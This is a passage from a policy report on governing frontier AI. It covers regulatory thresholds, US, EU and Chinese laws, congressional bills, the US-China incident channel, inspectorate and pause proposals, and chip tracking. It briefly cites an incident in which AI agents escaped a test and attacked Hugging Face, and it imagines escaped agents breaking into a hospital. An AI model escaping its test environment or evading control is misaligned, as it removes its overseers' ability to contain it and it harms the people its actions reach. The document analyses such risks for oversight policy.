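A compute threshold is the easiest test to apply early, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will need beforehand. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 6²), which is below both the American threshold of 10²⁶ and the European one of 10²⁵.

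A revenue threshold spares firms that can't afford lawyers and auditors, and a regulator can check it from a company's accounts. A bill in Utah, for example, covered only frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. But a revenue threshold also exempts companies that have no customers and could still build a dangerous model.

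A capability threshold deals with the danger more directly. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, described in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would have the US Department of Commerce decide which capabilities pose a significant risk to security or public safety. Developers of models with those capabilities would have seven days to report dangerous activity. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

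Many laws also depend on where a company offers its model. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that put models on the European market, and China regulates services offered to the public in mainland China. This gives a government leverage over a company that wants customers in its country, but much less over someone abroad who posts a model online for free download.

### Laws already on the books

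US states have acted ahead of Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have enacted frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, or plans for finding and reducing severe risks.

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. China has no single equivalent, so the table uses its 2023 measures on generative AI and related rules.

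| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Any size, if the public in mainland China can use the service |
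| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Remove illegal content, label AI output; security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None specific to AI; usually four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents |
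| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| Open-weight models | Full duties if they pose systemic risk; smaller open-source models need less documentation | No exemption | No exemption | Cover public services built on them, but not development that stays out of public use |

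The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In California, companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general enforces the penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).

A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could owe €300 million in fines in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The EU also requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks they find. California and New York mostly require a company to publish its own plan and follow it, so a company with a weak plan can still comply.

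The original text of New York's law included independent safety testing but was "severely weakened", according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Alex Bores, who wrote the law, proposed a federal version that would restore the testing. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring outside audits of whether companies follow their own plans. Its law covers only the very largest developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

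A law's definition of an incident matters as much as its deadline. Under SB 53 as California enacted it, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably would not have qualified on that ground. The July text of the federal FRONTIER bill has no such condition.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law. It was considering three main bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who tests models and how much a developer must prove before releasing one.

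The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers that the government licenses. Its July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and divides their developers by size over the previous three years:

- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
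- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A licensed verifier must also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves too dangerous, but it can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems.

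The thresholds have two weaknesses. The audits apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so one that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would escape them. The regulator could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though cheaper training will let smaller developers build models with dangerous capabilities.

The bill's July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The campaign group Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems earlier. The regulator would have 180 days after enactment to write the main rules, and the first safety frameworks and audits would be due after a year.

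The MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers. Developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under FRONTIER a release can go ahead unless the government intervenes. Senator Adam Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use as well. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep people involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills.

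They think the bill's biggest problem is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, that would be September 2028. By then, a given capability might need less than a twentieth of the compute it needs now.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that sponsors introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But its definitions exclude the attack that inspired it, because they cover only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing,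 and the attack began during a test of an unreleased model.

All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They can reintroduce the bills, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and prefers companies to police themselves, as in the voluntary White House Accord (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would also need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

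States can keep acting in the meantime. As introduced, FRONTIER would have stopped them from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Its co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That month California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

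### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would regulate every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute.

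The government has not yet set a threshold, a starting date or the size of the penalties. Piper Alderman notes that the government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". A definition based on that description would exclude almost all small developers.

### Three developers that the thresholds miss

Suppose a startup with 20 employees downloads an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The startup uses another 10²² operations to fine-tune the model for legal work, then sells the result in Europe and the United States.

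Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Here that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times what the startup used. The original developer had to test the model for systemic risk, but the startup doesn't have to test it again, even though fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The startup may still have duties because of how customers use its product. European rules on AI for screening job applicants, for example, don't depend on training compute.

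The model is also too small for the American frontier laws. If training the original model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, a lawyer could argue that the startup had trained a frontier model, because both SB 53 and FRONTIER count the original training as well as later fine-tuning. But the startup would still earn far too little for SB 53's main duties to apply, and spend far too little for FRONTIER's audits. Only China's rules would apply regardless of the startup's size, if it offered the product to the public there.

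A startup that trains its own biology model can escape these laws more completely. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with one billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of genetic and protein data, would need about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹). That is less than 1/5,000 of the European threshold and less than 1/50,000 of the American one.

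Lowering these thresholds would not bring the startup's model under these laws. The EU's rules are for general-purpose models, and SB 53 and FRONTIER cover only models that developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks. A model that designs proteins meets neither description, however dangerous it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The startup's model would have fallen below that threshold too, by a factor of about 55. Criminal law still forbids the startup from knowingly helping someone make a biological weapon, but it doesn't require the startup to check whether its model could help someone do so.

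The third developer is an individual who publishes a free autonomous agent. The agent runs on someone else's model, so its author has not trained anything and compute thresholds don't apply. Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises this as a general objection to regulating models, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. The EU exempts most free, open-source AI systems, but the author may still have to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

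The company behind a hosted model may have duties under the frontier laws and can cut off an agent that uses the model, but nobody has that control if the agent uses a downloaded model. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. WLRN describes these as guidelines for organisations, so they might do little about an agent that someone runs at home.

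### What a lower threshold would cost

Covering everyone would close some of these gaps but heavily burden small developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes close to this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), even a small AI company would need a federal charter. Its executives would have to certify its safety every three months under penalty of perjury. Its board would need a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, so a startup with two founders would have more outsiders than founders on its board. The proposal doesn't yet define an "AI company", so it isn't clear whether someone who fine-tunes a model or publishes an agent would count.

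Requiring every startup to undergo a full safety audit could be wasteful. Suppose 2,000 startups each pay $100,000 for an audit, and two of them have a dangerous model. Even if the audits catch both, the startups together spend $200 million, or $100 million for each dangerous model found. That money could not go to other safety work, and some harmless startups would close.

Supporters of high thresholds stress this burden. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one backer who says that basing coverage on research spending lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". Industry groups also complain that state laws differ. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion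 through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Most of it is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, so it doesn't measure what startups spend on compliance. The state frontier laws add little to that spending, because their main duties don't apply to startups.

High thresholds make sense for loss of control as long as the most capable models need enormous training runs. They work much less well for misuse, because a criminal can already commit fraud with a small model on ordinary hardware, and a narrow biology model could be dangerous without approaching the frontier.

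### Reaching small developers without auditing them all

A cheap test for dangerous capabilities could show which small developers need a full audit. If each of the 2,000 startups took a $2,000 screening test and 40 failed, the tests would cost $4 million and the audits another $4 million. As long as the test flagged both dangerous models, the startups would find them for $8 million instead of the $200 million it would cost to audit everyone. Most startups could skip the test if a law required it only for models trained on certain data, such as the genetic sequences of human viruses.

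The saving depends on a reliable test, and later fine-tuning or new tools can outdate its result. Some developers might also avoid testing to be able to deny knowing about a danger, so a law would have to require the test for the riskiest kinds of model. The European Commission can already designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it, but that power wouldn't cover the narrow biology model.

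Legislators could also place duties on the companies that small developers rely on. All three developers above are likely to use a cloud company, a hosted model or a site that publishes models and code. A publishing site could require a test result before listing a biology model, and a cloud company could check the identity of customers who rent many chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large, potentially dangerous models.

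A government can supervise a few hosts more easily than thousands of startups. But a cloud company usually can't tell what a customer is training without looking into confidential work, and a host that faces heavy fines may remove harmless models to be safe. Developers can also do small training runs on their own hardware.

Under liability rules, governments don't have to predict which developers are dangerous, because a developer pays only after causing harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This should strongly affect a frontier developer with billions of dollars to lose, but a startup can't pay for a disaster. If a startup has $2 million in assets and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100,000. The startup's own expected loss is only $200, so liability alone gives it almost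 no reason to buy a $2,000 test.

Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge less to startups that tested their models. But it would be hard to make an anonymous developer buy a policy. A liability law would also have to specify who pays when someone modifies an open-weight model. If the original developer had to pay for everything others did with its weights, it would probably stop publishing them, but a full exemption would give it less reason to test them before release.

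A public testing service would help startups that want to be careful but have no virologists or security experts on staff. It would also keep dangerous test questions in one secure place instead of spreading them among thousands of firms. CAISI could run it, but its current budget is $15 million a year, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. At $100,000 per audit, that would pay for only 150 audits, even if CAISI did nothing else. In June, Trahan's office proposed raising the budget to $100 million, enough for 1,000 audits. Courts could encourage startups to use the service by treating a good result as evidence that they had taken reasonable care.

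A national law can require a test, but a developer can avoid the test by publishing a model from a country without that rule. People everywhere could then download the model, including in the country that required the test.

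## Agreements between states

Only an agreement between governments could stop developers from publishing their models wherever the rules are weakest. The United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all frontier models and the best open-weight ones. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit what their companies build or publish.

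### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side sent technical experts, while the Chinese side sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats this mismatch as a lesson for later rounds. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the United States saw them as a specialised way to manage security risks.

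More than two years passed without another round. President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), expected little at first beyond basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of the renewed talks that September, alongside trade negotiations.

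Trump and Xi announced the results after their Washington summit later that month. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House's list, which includes three points on AI. The countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. They agreed to create a communication channel for incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese government still uses "AI" in its own English statements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the dialogue and the channel. Separately, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

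In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published in China later that month, similarly proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

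Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that people must be involved in any major military operation. That would be the most concrete commitment so far, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

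It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as planned. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promise to mean the Shenzhen summit, but the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed a separate round for 27 November. If the summit was the promised exchange, it produced a general promise to cooperate and an unwritten understanding about military AI.

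### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. In mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

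If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message from the American government could help persuade China that nobody had ordered an attack. But the government could send that message only if the company had noticed the escape and reported it, and in 2026 some developers took months to notice. China might also doubt the message, because a government that had attacked the hospital deliberately would have reason to call it an accident too.

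In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warns that without shared criteria for reporting and responding to incidents, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The governments could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance on what evidence to send, such as the time the agents escaped, the addresses they used and a way to recognise their traffic. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information.

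It is even less clear how the channel would work for open-weight models. If a criminal in another country attacks an American bank with a downloaded Chinese model, the Chinese government may know no more about the attack than the bank does, and there may be nobody on the Chinese side who can send a warning.

### Criminals and terrorists as common ground

Neither government gains if a terrorist group makes a biological weapon or a criminal gang empties bank accounts in both countries. An agreement against such groups would also let both governments keep their own advanced models, so it could seem the easiest place to begin.

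The official texts offer only limited support for this idea. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes Xi as saying in September that the countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", but he did not say whose misuse he meant. The AI points in the White House's list do not mention criminals or terrorists.

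Bessent has spoken about AI-enabled attacks mainly as a reason to stay ahead of China. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His claim about Chinese models is too broad, because the hackers whom Anthropic exposed in 2026 were using Claude, an American model. It also blames China alone for a problem that both countries share.

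Existing police cooperation is more promising. In August 2026, China arrested 21 of its citizens for making or distributing chemicals used in illegal drugs, acting on information from American investigators. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against online fraud had also produced results and could go further. The same method could work against gangs that use AI for scams, with one country passing on names, accounts and payment records and the other making the arrests. Neither country would have to show the other a model or admit inspectors to a data centre.

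But arrests come after the harm, which would be too late for a biological attack. Preventing one might mean keeping certain models from being downloaded, and the two countries' interests diverge on that. Suppose a planned open-weight release creates a 1% annual chance of an attack that would cost each country $100 billion, and withholding the weights would halve that chance. Each country would gain $500 million a year on average. If withholding them cost China $800 million a year in lost business and influence, China would refuse, even though the two countries together would be $200 million a year better off. The United States could make the deal worthwhile for China by offering something in return, such as easier access to chips, but it has been tightening access instead.

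The shared interest is therefore a good basis for police cooperation and warnings about particular groups, but it helps much less in deciding which models companies may publish. Brookings lists how to treat open models among the questions the dialogue still has to address.

### Paris, the United Nations and the safety institutes

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting of governments and companies that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Libnanews (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and to provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover both malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties.

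The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies as signers, though Libnanews mentions only seven companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The call remains open to new supporters.

Because companies signed the text, it has some influence in the United States even though the government did not join. It is weakest on small actors, because the promise to interrupt models can't cover downloaded copies. Mistral AI, a French company that took part, publishes open-weight models.

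The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, which would bring the United States and China into the discussion. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways and still assess risk together.

In August 2025 the General Assembly of the United Nations, which includes nearly every country, created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 23 November 2026, the secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can propose a framework, but member states would have to write it. The United States and China can each veto enforcement by the Security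 Council.

Government scientists have gone further in working together. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and develop methods for doing so. In November 2024, institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. They have run joint tests to find out why the same model gets different results in different laboratories, since governments can hardly agree to ban a dangerous capability if their scientists measure it differently.

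The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, which shows that joint testing can cover a Chinese model even though China is not in the network. Testers can examine any open-weight model once its weights are released, but by then anyone else can download it. To test a closed model, they need the developer's cooperation, which Anthropic withheld from the British institute before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1.

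### An inspectorate for AI

Several proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Countries that accept its full safeguards declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then measure the material, install cameras and seals, and look for undeclared activity. If they find that a country has broken its obligations, the agency's board can report the violation to the Security Council.

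*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of OpenAI's leaders, proposed a similar authority for the most capable AI projects. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. This could reassure rival states, because each would have evidence about the other's largest projects from a source besides its own intelligence services.

The nuclear record also shows the limits of inspection. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors gave other governments warning, but those governments still had to decide how to respond. With an AI project, they could have less time to decide, since a company can change what it trains on its existing chips without building anything new.

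An AI inspectorate would affect non-state actors only indirectly. The IAEA relies on governments to guard their uranium and arrest smugglers. An AI inspectorate could similarly require governments to make developers protect their model weights from theft and test models before publishing them. But it could not inspect every home computer, and a model is far easier to smuggle than uranium because a thief can copy it without removing the original.

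### A joint laboratory

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because they wanted research facilities that none could easily afford alone. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" fall into two very different groups.

The modest version of an international laboratory would give scientists from many countries shared compute for safety research. Rival governments would have little reason to refuse, because they could join without giving up their own programmes. For the same reason, the laboratory would do nothing to stop them from racing. It would help most with discoveries that protect everyone once somebody makes them. Startups and hobbyists could also use its methods, though a criminal who wants a model without safeguards would ignore them.

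*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an ambitious agreement in which a single international laboratory has a monopoly on the most advanced AI and member countries ban such work everywhere else. If every capable country joined, there would be no rivals left to race. But members would have to agree on who directs the laboratory and who benefits from its work, and a country left outside might have more reason to build its own.

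A monopoly could do more about small actors than an inspectorate could, because no competing company would be publishing weights near the frontier. It would have to be much more secretive than CERN, which publishes its science. A single theft from the laboratory could also give the thief the most capable model in the world. A monopoly would not remove the open-weight models that people already have.

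### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that rival states may not trust each other enough for a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if a country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects out of fear before it could do so. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

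A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power or cooling of a data centre, and, as a last resort, bomb the centre. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat clearer and more stable by stating what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities and making projects open enough for rivals to see that they are harmless.

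Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that nobody can miss, but progress in AI is gradual and much of it happens inside a company's software. A government may therefore not know when a rival has passed a threshold. Waiting too long means the threat has failed, while acting too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Sabotage also becomes harder as developers spread training across many sites, and it cannot undo an advance once copies of the weights are hidden.

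Threatening to bomb data centres does not deter a terrorist cell that rents a server. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and propose a separate non-proliferation policy for such groups, in which governments track advanced chips, protect model weights and require safeguards on hosted models. They expect rival states to cooperate on this because terrorists threaten all of them. The non-proliferation policy faces the same dispute over open weights as the dialogue between the United States and China.

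Wang now seems less confident that controlling the technology is only a matter of strategy between states. In a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

### How long could a pause last?

Some campaigners and researchers want the United States and China to agree to pause development of their most capable models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals would find it worthwhile to keep such an agreement. The rivals are two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, whereas Gan's earlier model was of competing companies.

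The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. At the start, it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, compared with less than eight if it kept up its initial speed.

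If both countries agree to pause and the follower later cheats in secret, the leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and respond. The capability gap is the same as when the pause began, but both countries have kept installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. After two years, the follower's own research would go four times as fast, and it could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12.

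Inspectors must check more often when there is less time to respond. If restarting the leader's research took three months, for example, inspectors would have nine months to notice cheating with a 12-month catch-up time, but only three with a six-month one. Monitoring therefore becomes more expensive as the pause goes on. Once it costs either country more than that country gains from the agreement, the agreement is no longer worth keeping. In Gan's main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

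| Assumption | How long both countries would choose to keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never begin |

Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Cooperation is harder between similar rivals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

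These durations illustrate how the parts of an agreement fit together and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values that each country places on cooperation, winning and avoiding catastrophe. The model also fixes the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats at 12 months. If that time shrank too, the agreement could end sooner. The model includes only the financial cost of monitoring, whereas a real government might worry more about inspectors learning its secrets. Even when an agreement would benefit both countries, they could race in the model if each expects the other to.

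The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers. A pause that lets compute grow becomes harder to maintain, so a long one would also need cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. That is almost twice as long as the most favourable case in the table, though Plan A also calls for counting chips and confining training to audited data centres.

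Gan's model includes only the two governments. A pause would give small actors fewer new capabilities to copy, but capabilities that had already spread would keep getting cheaper. A third country that hadn't joined the pause could also overtake both.

### Why governments may refuse

Trump sees AI as a race, and he told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins." Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and he was reluctant to add safeguards that might cost the United States its lead. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He has also said that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, so he seems to object to rules that slow American companies rather than to all rules.

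Gan's calculations partly support him. If the leading country caps its monthly risk while its rival keeps racing, the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the worldwide chance rises because the rival can catch up when models are most dangerous. This is a reason not to slow down alone for long, but also a reason to seek a mutual agreement, since continuing to race offers no protection if the winning model is out of control.

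Many in China suspect that American talk of safety is cover for a technology blockade. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request for talks to fear of losing the race, and expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

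Suspicion between the United States and China makes verification harder to negotiate. An American inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre to check compliance with a safety agreement could also learn how well US export controls were working. China could reasonably ask for a promise that inspectors' findings would not lead to new restrictions, which the United States would find difficult to give.

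Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that distrust need not prevent every agreement, and that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. The incident channel fits that description because a country can send a warning about an escaped model without trusting the recipient very much, whereas a pause would require far more trust.

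Chatham House, a British think tank, has found that a serious agreement may come only after a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly predicted to VOA that there would be repeated deadly mistakes with military AI until one was bad enough to change minds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and before it had caused a disaster.

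A crisis could also make agreement less likely. If nobody could tell whether an attack came from a rival government, a criminal with a downloaded model or an AI agent that had escaped from a test, countries might blame each other and speed up their AI development. Governments that had already agreed on what evidence to exchange would have a better chance of identifying the source before that happened.

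## Limits on computing power, and the small clusters that escape them

If governments agreed to limit AI development, their inspectors would need something to count. Chips are easier to track than algorithms and data, which anyone can copy in seconds, because chips are physical objects and a frontier training run needs thousands of them.

Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. China is developing its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may weaken.

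Large sites are also hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Supplying that much power takes a substation and transmission lines that satellites can see. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car can draw.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Barnett and colleagues consider shipment tracking technically ready, but not hardware that lets a chip report its own location.

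### The draft agreement

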